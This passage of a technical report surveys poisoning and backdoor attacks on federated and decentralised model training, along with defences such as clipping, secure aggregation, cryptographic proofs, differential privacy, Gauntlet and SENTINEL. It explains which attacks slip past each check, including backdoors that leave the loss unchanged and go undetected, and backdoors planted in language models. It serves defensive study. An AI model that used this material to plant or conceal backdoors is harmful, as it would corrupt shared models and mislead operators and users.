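Clipping and trimmed mean stopped only the burst, and trimmed mean made the steady attack more successful than under plain averaging. Krum stopped the steady attack but not the burst, because the enlarged updates were close to one another and so looked like a group of agreeing workers. This failure requires several attackers in the same round, which is rare when workers are selected at random.

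A backdoor divided among several workers also depends on coordination. Earlier work made this attack look much more dangerous than it was by assuming that the server picked all the attackers in the same round. When the server picked workers at random and used plain averaging, *BackFed* found that the divided backdoor succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for the undivided one. On FEMNIST, with 3,550 workers and 30 picked per round, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%.

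An attacker may need to keep sending poisoned updates, because training on honest updates can erase a backdoor. After the attack on CIFAR-10 stopped, the fixed-pattern backdoor stayed above a 50% success rate for 263 rounds under plain averaging, but only 20 under trimmed mean. On FEMNIST it lasted 48 rounds under plain averaging. An operator who stopped accepting outside updates and continued training with trusted workers might therefore remove some backdoors without identifying the attackers.

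Realistic selection did not help the detectors. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the selected workers would be malicious on average, so flagging workers at random would be right about 15% of the time. Only 4.1% of the workers FLAME flagged were malicious, and it caught 11.5% of malicious updates. The backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time with FLAME, more often than with no defence. Multi-Krum caught 83% of malicious updates and reduced the success rate to 12.2%, but the researchers gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server wouldn't know.

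Some of the measured attack success comes from the backdoor's trigger rather than from poisoning. In *BackFed*, one attack's optimised trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any malicious worker had sent an update, so no check on workers could have prevented those errors.

### Where the reassuring assumptions hold

The reassuring results apply best to a company that trains on millions of phones, verifies that each is a real device running the genuine app, and picks a tiny random fraction of them. Clipping and a limit on local data may well be enough against untargeted attacks there. The evidence on backdoors is weaker, because the main tests by Chen and colleagues used at least 1% malicious workers and those in *BackFed* used at least 10%. These tests don't show whether a backdoor could survive at 0.1% or 0.01%.

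Open platforms differ because joining may require very little. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) pointed out that when all workers have equal influence, enough Sybils can overpower any number of honest workers. On a platform with 1,000 honest workers, about 111 extra accounts would make up 10% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the platform keeps Sybils out. They argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before using federated learning. Whether their results apply to a crowdsourced platform therefore depends largely on what it requires to open an account (a deposit, a verified identity or a certified device).

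Small consortia lose the benefit of random selection because every member usually takes part in every round. In a group of ten hospitals, one dishonest member is 10% of the workers and can attack in any round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data from a small share of the members' customers or patients had no effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test a member that manipulates its own updates, which they argue is unlikely because of contracts, professional IT staff and the risk of prosecution. This may be true of banks, but it is a judgement about incentives, and the contract would not bind an insider or a long-term intruder.

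Selecting workers by reputation also weakens the protection. Suppose a platform with 100 workers picks ten at random from the 40 with the highest reputation, and all ten attackers are among those 40 because their poisoning leaves the scores unchanged. Compared with picking from all 100 workers, the chance of selecting at least four attackers in a round rises from 0.8% to 20%, and the chance that attackers make up at least half of the round rises from 0.07% to 5%. Coordinated attacks, which random selection from all workers had made impractical, would then be possible in one round out of five.

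## What secure aggregation hides and what cryptographic proofs can check

Most of the detection layers described so far need to read each worker's update, which is a privacy risk because anyone who sees an update may be able to reconstruct some of the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation removes this risk by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides most of the evidence about individual workers.

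### How the masks cancel

Secure aggregation usually hides workers' updates with random masks. Each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the number cancels out when the server adds up all the updates. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) extends this method.

In the first worked example of averaging, workers A, B and C had weighted updates of +0.01, −0.03 and +0.03, or +1, −3 and +3 in hundredths. Suppose A and B agree on the number 37, A and C on 82, and B and C on 54. All arithmetic wraps around from 99 to 0, as on a clock.

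| Worker | Weighted update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +37 + 82 | 120, which wraps to 20 |
| B | −3 | −37 + 54 | 14 |
| C | +3 | −82 − 54 | −133, which wraps to 67 |

The server adds 20, 14 and 67 and gets 101, which wraps to 1, or +0.01, the same result as before. Each number sent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so no single number reveals anything about the update behind it. If the server colluded with both B and C, however, it could subtract A's masks and read A's update. Real systems use a much larger range and a separate mask for every parameter.

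If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the server gets 34 instead of −2, because the masks shared with C remain in the total. To prevent this, workers give one another pieces of their secret keys in advance. If enough workers remain, they can combine these pieces to rebuild the missing masks.

Suppose B is malicious and uses an update of +40 instead of −3. It sends 57, which looks no more suspicious than 14. The server gets a total of 44 and can't tell who caused the change.

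### Which layers still work

Secure aggregation disables every layer that compares individual updates, including Krum, FLAME, MESAS and FLTrust's trust score. The server also can't shorten long updates or test each worker's model, so it loses the evidence behind most reputation scores.

Admission checks, random selection and tests of the shared model still work with secure aggregation. The server can reject a round that makes the model worse and lower the reputation of everyone who took part, as *Fast, Private, and Protected* proposes. But poisoning that leaves the main-task metrics unchanged passes these tests. Methods for removing poisoning are also compatible with secure aggregation because they need only the shared model, but fine-tuning alone failed in Fenaux and colleagues' tests.

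### Proving that a hidden update is small

Two cryptographic tools let the server check properties of an update without seeing it. A commitment fixes a number in advance while keeping it secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the secret number is true and reveals nothing else about it.

In RoFL, each worker commits to every parameter of its update, then proves either that each parameter lies within a permitted range or that the update's length is below a limit. The length proof must account for wrapping. On the 100-number clock, a one-parameter update of 10 has a squared length of 100, which wraps to 0, so the update would appear to have zero length. Workers therefore also prove that every parameter is small enough to prevent wrapping.

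Lycklama and colleagues set the limit on update size at 1.5 times the median of the sizes that workers report. Honest workers shorten any update that exceeds the limit. False reports can't move the median far as long as most workers are honest.

The result is correct only if the server follows the protocol, but the updates stay private even if it doesn't, as long as it colludes with only a limited share of workers. If the masks don't cancel, the server abandons the round and tries again with other workers, so a malicious worker can still cause delays.

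For a model with 262,000 parameters, each worker needed about 155 seconds per round to produce the proof on a powerful computer and about eight minutes on a weaker one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each worker's proof. Workers sent 51 MB for the range proof (48 times as much as an unprotected update) and 75 MB for the length proof (72 times as much).

Lycklama and colleagues reduced the time for the range proof from 154 seconds to 9 by checking only some of the parameters. The server picks them at random after the workers have committed to their updates. If 0.5% of an update's parameters break the limit, about 3,700 checks have a one in 100 million chance of missing all of them. But if only ten parameters break it, the same number of checks has a 13% chance of finding one. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. In *ACORN*, Bell,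 Gascón and colleagues (2023) consider partial checks insufficient, because a large change to one or a few parameters can corrupt a model. A platform worried about backdoors would be safer with the full proof.

### Cheaper proofs and richer checks

ACORN lets a worker commit to its whole update with a single 256-bit value, which greatly reduces the data it has to send. A laptop took less than 80 seconds to produce the validity proof for 250,000 parameters. One version, ACORN-detect, detects an invalid update but then has to abandon the round. The other, ACORN-robust, identifies the cheating workers and excludes them, but it guarantees privacy only if the server follows the protocol.

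*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that can check more than an update's size. Each worker splits its update into pieces and gives one to every other worker, and the pieces reveal nothing unless enough workers combine them. The other workers then jointly verify a proof that the update passes a public test. The test could, for example, compare the update with a reference that the server publishes, but it can't compare hidden updates with one another. The system can tolerate up to about a third of the workers being malicious. It relies on the server to exclude invalid updates but keeps each valid update hidden from it.

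With 100 workers, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit recogniser to the same accuracy as without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per round. Its main drawback is high bandwidth use, as shown in Bell and colleagues' comparison for 1,000 workers and a model with about 262,000 parameters.

| Scheme | What each worker proves | Result if a worker cheats | Data each worker sends |
|---|---|---|---|
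| Secure aggregation only | Nothing | The error goes into the sum | 1.03 MB |
| RoFL | Its update is within a size limit | The server abandons the round | Over 51 MB |
| ACORN-detect | Its update is within a size limit | The server abandons the round | 1.03 MB |
| ACORN-robust | Its update is within a size limit | The server leaves the worker out | 1.35 MB |
| EIFFeL | Its update passes a public test | The server leaves the worker out | 240 GB (extrapolated) |

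ACORN-robust sends less data but takes more exchanges of messages, and a phone may disconnect during any of them. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) estimate in *Armadillo* that it would need 9 to 13 exchanges per round for 500 to 2,000 workers. Their own system, also called Armadillo, needs three. For a model with about 16,000 parameters, each Armadillo worker spends about 15 seconds on proofs and sends 660 KB. They designed it for small models, and the settings they tested assume that at most 5% of workers are malicious.

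*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) also uses proofs that updates stay within a size limit, but bases them on lattice problems instead of the discrete logarithms behind these earlier proofs. Its method can identify a worker whose masks don't match those of its partners.

Armadillo guarantees that malicious workers can affect the sum only by misreporting their updates within the permitted range. This stops an attacker from overwhelming the average, but still allows poisoning that keeps updates within the normal range.

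Catching this kind of poisoning might require comparing hidden updates, which several protocols can do. BREA and ByzSecAgg run versions of Multi-Krum on updates split among several parties, while ShieldFL compares the directions of encrypted updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* explains why such comparisons require so much computation. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but a private program has to do the same amount of work whatever the numbers are, because stopping early would reveal something about them. Computing a median or sorting a list takes many of these comparisons.

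In the paper's own protocol, the server sees every update and proves to outsiders that it filtered and averaged them correctly. Generating and verifying the proofs takes minutes, and the average loss of accuracy was under 4%. The proofs hide which updates the server rejected and how many, so an adaptive attacker gets less feedback.

Dividing the work between two or more servers can make input checks much more efficient, as long as the servers don't collude. But *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues) points out that if a server is malicious, existing protocols of this kind mainly guarantee privacy and don't ensure that the inputs are valid.

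### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program, so others can verify which code is running. A server can decrypt individual updates inside this environment, run any filter on them and release only the result. Detection layers that compare updates can then work again, with far less extra computation than encryption requires.

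Hardware can also monitor workers. *SoK: Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, which keeps a protected record of the steps a device takes during training. On CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, Sentinel added about 1.5 seconds per worker in each round, and the server checked each record in about 5 milliseconds.

Everyone involved must trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have found attacks that weaken the protection. The signed statement also shows only which program the processor loaded, so someone still has to review the code to check that it trains or filters correctly.

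### Proving that training was correct

A proof of training establishes more than a size limit does. It shows that an update came from running the prescribed program on a dataset the worker committed to, starting from the current shared model. A worker therefore could not enlarge its update or design one directly to suit an attack.

These proofs are too slow for most federations. According to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the Kaizen system needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. A worker that takes 16 steps per round would need almost four hours to prove each round. *zkLLMPoT* certifies the outcome of training a much larger language model in less time than earlier systems take to prove a single step, but a federated server would still need a certificate from every worker.

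Other systems prove only how well a model performs, which is easier. In *VerifBFL* (2025), workers prove that their models reach a given accuracy. Rizzini and colleagues report that this takes about 80 seconds for a digit recogniser, after a one-time setup of 13 minutes, and that checking the proof takes about 0.6 seconds. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), a worker tests a model on its private data and proves that the loss is below a threshold, which takes about half a second on the same kind of task. Such a proof could prevent workers from reporting false results when they test models for the server. However, neither proof covers inputs missing from the worker's data, which explains why Bouchiha and Blanc warn that backdoored models can pass *VerifBFL*'s check.

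### Correct training on dishonest data

Suppose a worker labels all its pictures of dogs as cats, commits to this dataset and runs the prescribed program. The proof of training is valid because the update comes from that program and that data. The commitment prevents the worker from changing the data later, but it doesn't show whether the labels are right. The update may also be of ordinary size, and the model may be accurate on the worker's own data. Rizzini and colleagues conclude that poisoning remains possible even when workers prove which data they used and that they trained correctly.

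*End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) comes closest to filling this gap. In its system, workers prove that their training data came from certified devices, without revealing the data. This would expose a factory that invented its sensor readings, but not someone who held a heater against a genuine sensor or added a false label to a genuine photograph.

Certified devices could also make Sybils harder to create, if one device can't support many accounts. None of the 13 systems in Rizzini and colleagues' survey fully solves the Sybil problem.

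Free-riders can benefit from similar gaps. The proofs in *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) show that a model's outputs were computed correctly, but the paper acknowledges that workers can still submit trivially small or essentially unchanged updates.

### How much proofs restrict an attacker

Even if proofs can't stop poisoning, they reduce what an attacker can do. Lycklama and colleagues measured how much protection a size limit gives. They used a digit dataset with 3,383 workers, 30 per round, and CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, 40 per round. Both datasets were distributed unevenly among the workers.

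Without a limit on update size, one malicious worker could plant a backdoor in a single round by greatly enlarging its update. The limit stopped this attack, including three versions designed to evade it. It also worked well against a worker who attacked in every round, if the backdoor affected common inputs such as ordinary sevens or green cars. A limit of 1.5 times the median kept the success rate of these repeated attacks below 10%, compared with above 95% on digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10 without a limit.

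The protection weakened as the number of attackers grew. On digits, the attack success rate was close to zero when up to 6.6% of the workers in each round were malicious, but above 50% when 26.7% were. On CIFAR-10, the rate was low with up to 5% malicious workers and above 50% when half were malicious.

Backdoors affecting rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style or pictures of one airline's planes, were much harder to stop. With one malicious worker in every round, the attack's success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, despite the size limit. Honest workers had few examples of these inputs, so their updates did little to correct the model. Adding an artificial pattern to common inputs had a similar effect. *BackFed* found the same contrast between single bursts and steady attacks when the server clipped updates.

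These experiments also suggest how much a proof of training would add to a size limit. When the target was common inputs, attackers who only poisoned their data were at least 60% as successful as those who could send any update within the size limit. A proof of training would therefore have reduced the attackers' remaining success by at most 40%. For rare inputs, the reduction would have been at most about half, and for images of random noise, the two kinds of attack were about equally successful. Most of the measured benefit comes from the proof of size, which takes much less computation than a proof of training.

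Random selection makes a steady attack harder. On the digit dataset, an attacker would need to control about 113 of the 3,383 workers, or 3.3%, to have one selected per round on average. On a platform with weak identity checks, the attacker might only need to register 113 accounts.

### Limiting influence with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which FLAME's noise calculation draws on, can also limit a single worker's effect on the final model. The server clips each update, averages the updates and adds random noise. If the guarantee covers each worker's whole contribution to training, including that worker multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. Practical versions also allow a small probability that this bound fails. One possible outcome is that the finished model contains a particular backdoor,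 so the guarantee covers poisoning that passes every other check, although it doesn't identify the attacker.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of malicious workers grows. Each one multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ of them multiply it by $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and the model would have a certain harmful behaviour with probability 0.1% without attackers, the bound with $k$ attackers is $0.1\% \times e^k$.

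| Malicious workers | Highest possible probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 7 | No useful limit |

Seven Sybils would therefore be enough to make this guarantee useless.

The loss of accuracy from added noise depends heavily on the number of workers. If the server adds noise to each parameter of the sum with a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit $C$, the noise in the average has a length of about $C\sqrt{d}/m$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $m$ the number of workers. For the digit recogniser with 1,663,370 parameters, this is about $0.13C$ with 10,000 workers and $13C$ with 100. With 100 workers, the noise is therefore 13 times as long as the longest update a worker may send, and would probably ruin the model. Noise alone caused a similar loss of accuracy in FLAME's test with 100 workers per round.

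Workers can also add noise to their own updates before sending them, which hides the updates without secure aggregation. Lycklama and colleagues consider this impractical in many situations because it requires so much noise. Rizzini and colleagues add that a malicious worker who chooses its own noise can send arbitrary values. Having the server add the noise avoids this problem, but the server can't clip updates hidden by secure aggregation. The guarantee then depends on a proof that each update is within a size limit, like those in RoFL or ACORN.

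Differential privacy limits honest workers' influence on the model in the same way as attackers'. Suppose only three workers hold examples of a rare class, and without them the model would have a 1% chance of learning to recognise it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, their data can raise that chance to at most 20%. Lycklama and colleagues argue that models have to memorise unusual examples to handle rare groups well, and that backdoors exploit the same ability. Enough noise to prevent backdoors may therefore also prevent the model from learning about those groups.

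## What deployed platforms run and what attacks have been reported

Operators usually build a federated system with a toolkit that handles communication and aggregation, so the easiest defences to switch on are those the toolkit includes. Chen and colleagues, who tested backdoors under practical conditions, also surveyed 14 toolkits. All offer plain averaging, but only three list a defence against poisoning: IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and the University of Cambridge's Flower.

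| What the toolkit lists | Industry (9 toolkits) | Universities (5 toolkits) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9 | 5 |
| At least one privacy technique | 9 | 5 |
| Secure aggregation | 4 | 3 |
| A defence against poisoning | 2 | 1 |

Five industry toolkits meant for real deployments list plain averaging as their only aggregation rule. Most of the others add rules such as FedProx, which helps with uneven data but does not screen out attackers.

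The survey names two defences, Krum and a stricter rule built on it called Bulyan. In the *BackFed* benchmark, Krum stopped a steady backdoor attack but failed to stop one delivered in a single burst. IBM FL and Flower each list Krum and secure aggregation, but an operator can't normally use these two features together.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the defences' complexity and to the computation and extra infrastructure they need. The survey covers what the toolkits include, which may differ from what operators run. A company could have added its own checks, or could use IBM FL without turning Krum on.

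### How Gauntlet selects workers

The operators of one platform for open training of language models have published how they choose and pay workers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware can join without approval or identification.

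These workers don't bring private data. The platform assigns each of them part of a public text collection in every round, which removes much of the data heterogeneity that makes honest workers hard to tell from attackers elsewhere. A validator, a participant that has put tokens at risk as a guarantee of honest work, then scores the updates:

1. It runs quick checks on many workers. The update has to arrive on time and in the right format, and a few of the worker's parameters have to match the validator's closely enough to show that the worker isn't more than about three steps out of date.
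2. It picks a few workers at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on a random sample of text.
3. It repeats the measurement on the text assigned to that worker and compares the two results.
4. It ranks the workers it has just tested by their results on the random text and revises their long-term ratings.
5. It combines the rating with the results of the other checks, and only the highest-scoring workers' updates enter the average.

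The measurement in step 2 is:

$$\text{loss score} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta + \beta u, D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current shared model, $u$ is the worker's update, $D$ is the sample of text and $L$ is the loss. The factor $\beta$ shrinks the update, because applying too much of one worker's update can raise the loss even when the update is useful. A positive score means the update improved the model on that sample.

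Step 3 is meant to catch workers who copy someone else's update or submit the same one from several accounts. Training on a piece of text normally lowers the loss on that text more than on other text. The validator records +1 if a worker's update has this effect and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average. The table applies the two measurements to four imaginary workers.

| Worker | Loss reduction on random text | Loss reduction on assigned text | Running average over many rounds |
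|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as assigned | 0.010 | 0.014 | Close to 1 |
| Copied another worker's update | 0.010 | About 0.010 | Close to 0 |
| Sent random noise | −0.005 | About −0.005 | Close to 0 |
| Trained as assigned and added a backdoor | 0.010 | 0.014 | Close to 1 |

The validator multiplies the running average by the worker's long-term rating, so the copier's score falls to about zero even though its updates lower the loss. Each failed quick check cuts the running average by a quarter, so five in a row leave 24% of it.

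The ratings come from OpenSkill, a system designed to rank players in multiplayer games. Loss scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a worker who does nothing differently, but the workers' order within a round is more stable. OpenSkill builds a rating from these orderings and can compare workers whom the validator has never tested together.

Pay depends on the square of the gap between a worker's score and the lowest score. Two accounts that each score 5 points above the lowest score together earn half as much as one account that scores 10 points above it. This rewards people for putting their hardware behind one account instead of several. However, every selected account has equal weight in the average, so an attacker who doesn't care about income still gains influence from each extra account that is selected.

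### The 1.2-billion-parameter run and Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and then a much larger one, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*.

| | First run | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Rounds | 20,000 | About 6,190 |
| Active workers per round | Not reported | 24.4 on average |
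| Updates averaged per round | 15 | 16.9 on average, at most 20 |
| Limit on update size | All updates scaled to equal length | Updates scaled relative to the median length |
| Updates identified as malicious | Not reported | Not reported |

At least 70 different workers contributed to Covenant-72B. On average, 7.5 of the active workers in each round, or 31%, had their updates left out. This is not a count of attackers, because it includes spare workers the operators deliberately kept active to quickly replace any who dropped out. It also includes workers left out for failed checks, low-quality updates or suspected copying, and the paper gives no separate figures for these.

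The smaller model scored within half a percentage point of a centrally trained model on three standard tests. The larger model, Covenant-72B, answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. These results are good evidence that the selection kept out or outweighed anything that would have ruined the training, but they don't rule out a backdoor.

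In the first run, the validator measured the loss for only five workers per round. Since at least 15 workers took part, it tested each of them in no more than a third of the rounds on average. A worker with a high rating could therefore send a harmful update in a round when the validator didn't test it. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single very large update could do damage before the worker's score fell, which is partly why they scaled the updates to equal length. They also list malicious behaviour that the scoring doesn't detect as a remaining risk. They decided against more sophisticated robust aggregation because many such methods add a lot of computation or slow down training. Chen and colleagues give much the same reasons for the toolkits.

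Hardware limits who can join Covenant-72B. Its operators expected each worker to have at least eight B200 GPUs, which are expensive data-centre chips, and the comparison of assigned with random text makes it hard for several accounts to share one machine's work. Filling half of the 20 places would take about 80 chips, a much higher barrier than registering accounts on a platform for phones, but filling one place would take only eight.

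In the first run, the validator with the most tokens at stake decided which workers' updates entered the average, so if dishonest, it could have admitted an attacker directly. *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (The Block, 2026) reports that the company behind Covenant-72B announced on April 9, 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor because it considered the network's governance inconsistent with its promise of decentralisation. The complaint was about who controls the network, not about poisoning.

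### An update that lowers the loss and carries a backdoor

The fourth worker in the earlier example trained on the assigned text and also added a backdoor. If the backdoor doesn't disturb the ordinary training, Gauntlet's checks would give the following results.

| Check | Result for this update |
|---|---|
| Timing, format and synchronisation | Normal, because the worker follows the protocol |
| Loss on random text | Good, unless the sample contains the attacker's chosen feature |
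| Assigned compared with random text | Positive, because the worker did train on the assigned text |
| Long-term rating | Rises with each good result |
| Scaling by length | Keeps the update from outweighing the others but does not exclude it |

The random sample is unlikely to help. If the feature is a phrase that occurs in one document in a million and the validator samples 1,000 documents, the chance that the phrase appears in the sample is 0.1%. Even if it does, the loss would be only slightly higher on one document, and the validator averages that loss with 999 others.

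Selecting workers by performance also removes the protection of random selection, because a worker who keeps a high rating takes part in nearly every round. When 17 updates are averaged, one worker supplies about 6% of the result. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests on a digit recogniser, attackers who supplied a smaller share than this in every round eventually planted a backdoor on rare inputs, though a language model with 72 billion parameters may respond differently.

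As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Gauntlet against a backdoor. The 2025 paper simulated three workers, none of which tried to change what the model does. One trained normally, one processed twice as much data, and one had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings separated them correctly, which shows that Gauntlet rewards extra work and detects outdated models.

Research on other systems suggests what such a test might find. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found that one participant could introduce a hidden behaviour into a small language model while barely changing the validation loss, and that the behaviour often survived later safety training. Their experiment did not include Gauntlet or any other detection layer. An auditor who reviews the whole training run may also miss a backdoor. *PoTS* (2025),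 which proposes a way to verify training step by step, notes that an earlier method based on loss patterns and changes in the model's weights failed to detect backdoors.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a different kind of check in a related setting, where several organisations fine-tune a language model together without a central server. Each organisation trains an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, and exchanges it with its neighbours. One malicious participant could make the others' models refuse any prompt containing a secret phrase, even though the others had never trained on a poisoned example.

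The defence, CHORUS, lets each participant examine its neighbours' adapters and reject suspicious ones before averaging. It doesn't need shared test data or knowledge of the secret phrase. Across two datasets and two types of model, it reduced the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. A defender who knew exactly which participants were malicious would have done at most 0.6 percentage points better. These results were reported by the defence's inventors. They concern fine-tuning with adapters, so they don't show that the method would work on the compressed updates of a full training run. They do show that a backdoor in a language model can leave detectable traces, which Gauntlet's published checks don't test for.

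After the open run, Covenant-72B's operators fine-tuned the model themselves to turn it into a chatbot, which could also have weakened a backdoor. They used about 14.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 1.3% of the 1.1 trillion used before. They didn't measure the effect on backdoors, and in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning without a filter failed against backdoors.

### SENTINEL and training split into stages

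In Gauntlet, every worker trains a complete copy of the model. Some platforms instead divide the model into stages, each a group of layers, and give each worker one stage. This method, called pipeline training, lets people with smaller machines take part. A worker receives numbers called activations from the previous stage, processes them and passes the result on. Gradients then travel back through the stages. A malicious worker can corrupt the activations or the gradients, and the damage spreads to the honest workers who receive them.

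Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose placing trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier does the following:

1. During a warm-up period with only honest workers, it builds a running average of the signals at its stage.
2. It compares each new signal with that average using four distance measures, including the average absolute difference and the share of values whose sign has flipped.
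3. It flags any signal whose distance is too far from the typical distance among recent accepted signals.
4. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is 100 times the threshold. A worker loses one violation from its record after 100 clean steps.

For activations, the researchers calculated the running average as 90% of its old value plus 10% of the average of the workers' latest signals. If the running average is 2.0 and the latest signals average 3.0, it moves to 2.1. The verifier bases its threshold on the quartiles of recent distances, the values that divide the sorted distances into four equal parts. If the quartiles are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the gap between the outer two is 0.4. With a multiplier of 1.5, the verifier accepts distances within 0.6 of the median, from 0.4 to 1.6. It then adjusts the multiplier to keep the false positive rate near a chosen level,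 such as 1%.

When a verifier flags a worker, it alerts the verifiers downstream so that they don't flag honest workers for passing on corrupted signals. It also sends stored averages in place of the affected gradients, and training continues.

Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated attackers while training language models with 0.4 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 256 workers. In most tests, between 25% and 37.5% of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious. They measured detection by the F1 score for identifying malicious workers.

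The paper's introduction reports F1 scores for SENTINEL consistently above 90%, and its conclusion reports scores above 85%, but some of the detailed results are lower. In the main comparison of 24 attacks on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, F1 was above 90% for 16 attacks, between 85% and 89% for four, and zero for four. When attackers used a mixture of methods, F1 was between 87% and 90% on three datasets. It was 79.6% for the largest model, where SENTINEL caught 68.6% of the attackers.

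In some settings, SENTINEL banned many honest workers. When attackers sent outdated activations to a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught all of them, but only 37.5% of the workers it banned were malicious.

Under mixed attacks on one dataset, F1 was 87.8% with all four distance measures together and between 56% and 79% with any one alone. SENTINEL caught every attacker in a test where the attackers tracked the same running average as the verifier and tried to drift away from it gradually. Without the defence, validation loss in that test rose to about 7.8, compared with 3.8 in normal training.

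### The attacks SENTINEL missed

Dolatabadi and colleagues plotted F1 against validation loss for more than 75 attack settings. SENTINEL usually caught attacks that raised the loss a lot but sometimes missed weaker ones. The researchers conclude that it catches the attacks that matter most. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, undetected workers can move the training result away from the ideal by an amount proportional to the detection threshold.

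The four attacks with an F1 of zero, in which SENTINEL caught none of the attackers, raised the validation loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. Loss is logarithmic, so an increase of 0.17 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token is about 16% lower. Three other attacks raised the loss to between 3.94 and 3.97 even though SENTINEL caught at least 75% of the attackers, probably because banning them took 100 to 230 steps.

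A more basic limitation is that the plot measures harm by validation loss. If SENTINEL missed a backdoor that left performance unchanged, the point would appear among the weak attacks and look like a harmless failure. All the attacks in the study were meant to disrupt training. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that remain, and their proof about undetected workers concerns how well training converges, so it doesn't rule out a small change that affects only a few inputs.

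SENTINEL also requires more trust than the operators of an open platform might want to give. The operator has to control the verifiers, the first and last stages, and every worker during the warm-up. Each verifier costs an estimated $0.15 per hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker's machine. The final experiment used SWARM, an existing system for pipeline training, on 128 rented cloud machines with simulated attackers. This was a realistic technical test, but it involved no outside participants with their own reasons to attack.

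### Repeating the work

An older approach to pipeline training has a second worker repeat every computation. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, this detects every attack but trains at half the speed of SENTINEL (6,483 tokens per second compared with 12,966). A backdoored computation differs from the prescribed one even if the loss is the same, so an honest repetition would expose it.

When a platform assigns public text, workers don't supply the data, so repeating their training would check both the data and the computation. This could achieve more than cryptographic proofs of training, which don't expose false private data, but it would still miss poison that was already in the public text.

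A platform could save money by repeating only a random sample of rounds. If it repeated 10% of each worker's rounds and a worker deviated in 20, it would have an 88% chance of repeating at least one of those 20. The platform would need trusted machines for the repetitions and a way to allow for small numerical differences between machines.

Gauntlet's design conflicts with this approach. Lidin and colleagues want workers to improve on the standard training program, for example by processing more text or tuning its settings, and they pay more for better results. Workers appear to have done so, since the loss fell faster than in the centrally trained comparison during the first half of the run. But if honest workers may depart from the prescribed computation, a mismatch no longer shows that a worker is malicious. The platform would have to limit these changes or require workers to declare them.

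### Reported attacks and the meaning of silence

Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users' reports, by submitting large numbers of false reports. Google can notice such an attack because the reports come from identifiable accounts, a sudden surge is unusual, and if the attack works, spam starts to reach people who complain about it. The false reports also concern messages that the filter handles every day, so ordinary measurements of its accuracy would show the damage.

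Operators of open language-model training have also met uncooperative workers. In *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*, from TAO Daily, a publication that covers Bittensor, the founder of Covenant AI recalls that workers in the early runs behaved unpredictably and were free to experiment or attack. The team then changed the incentives so that useful work paid best. The article describes no particular attack. The 2025 Gauntlet paper reports that scaling the updates greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious workers, but it doesn't include how many there were or what they did.

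These accounts concern behaviour that the operators could see. Incentives that reward a lower loss discourage laziness and sabotage, but they don't discourage a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged. An attacker who plants one can collect the same pay as an honest worker.

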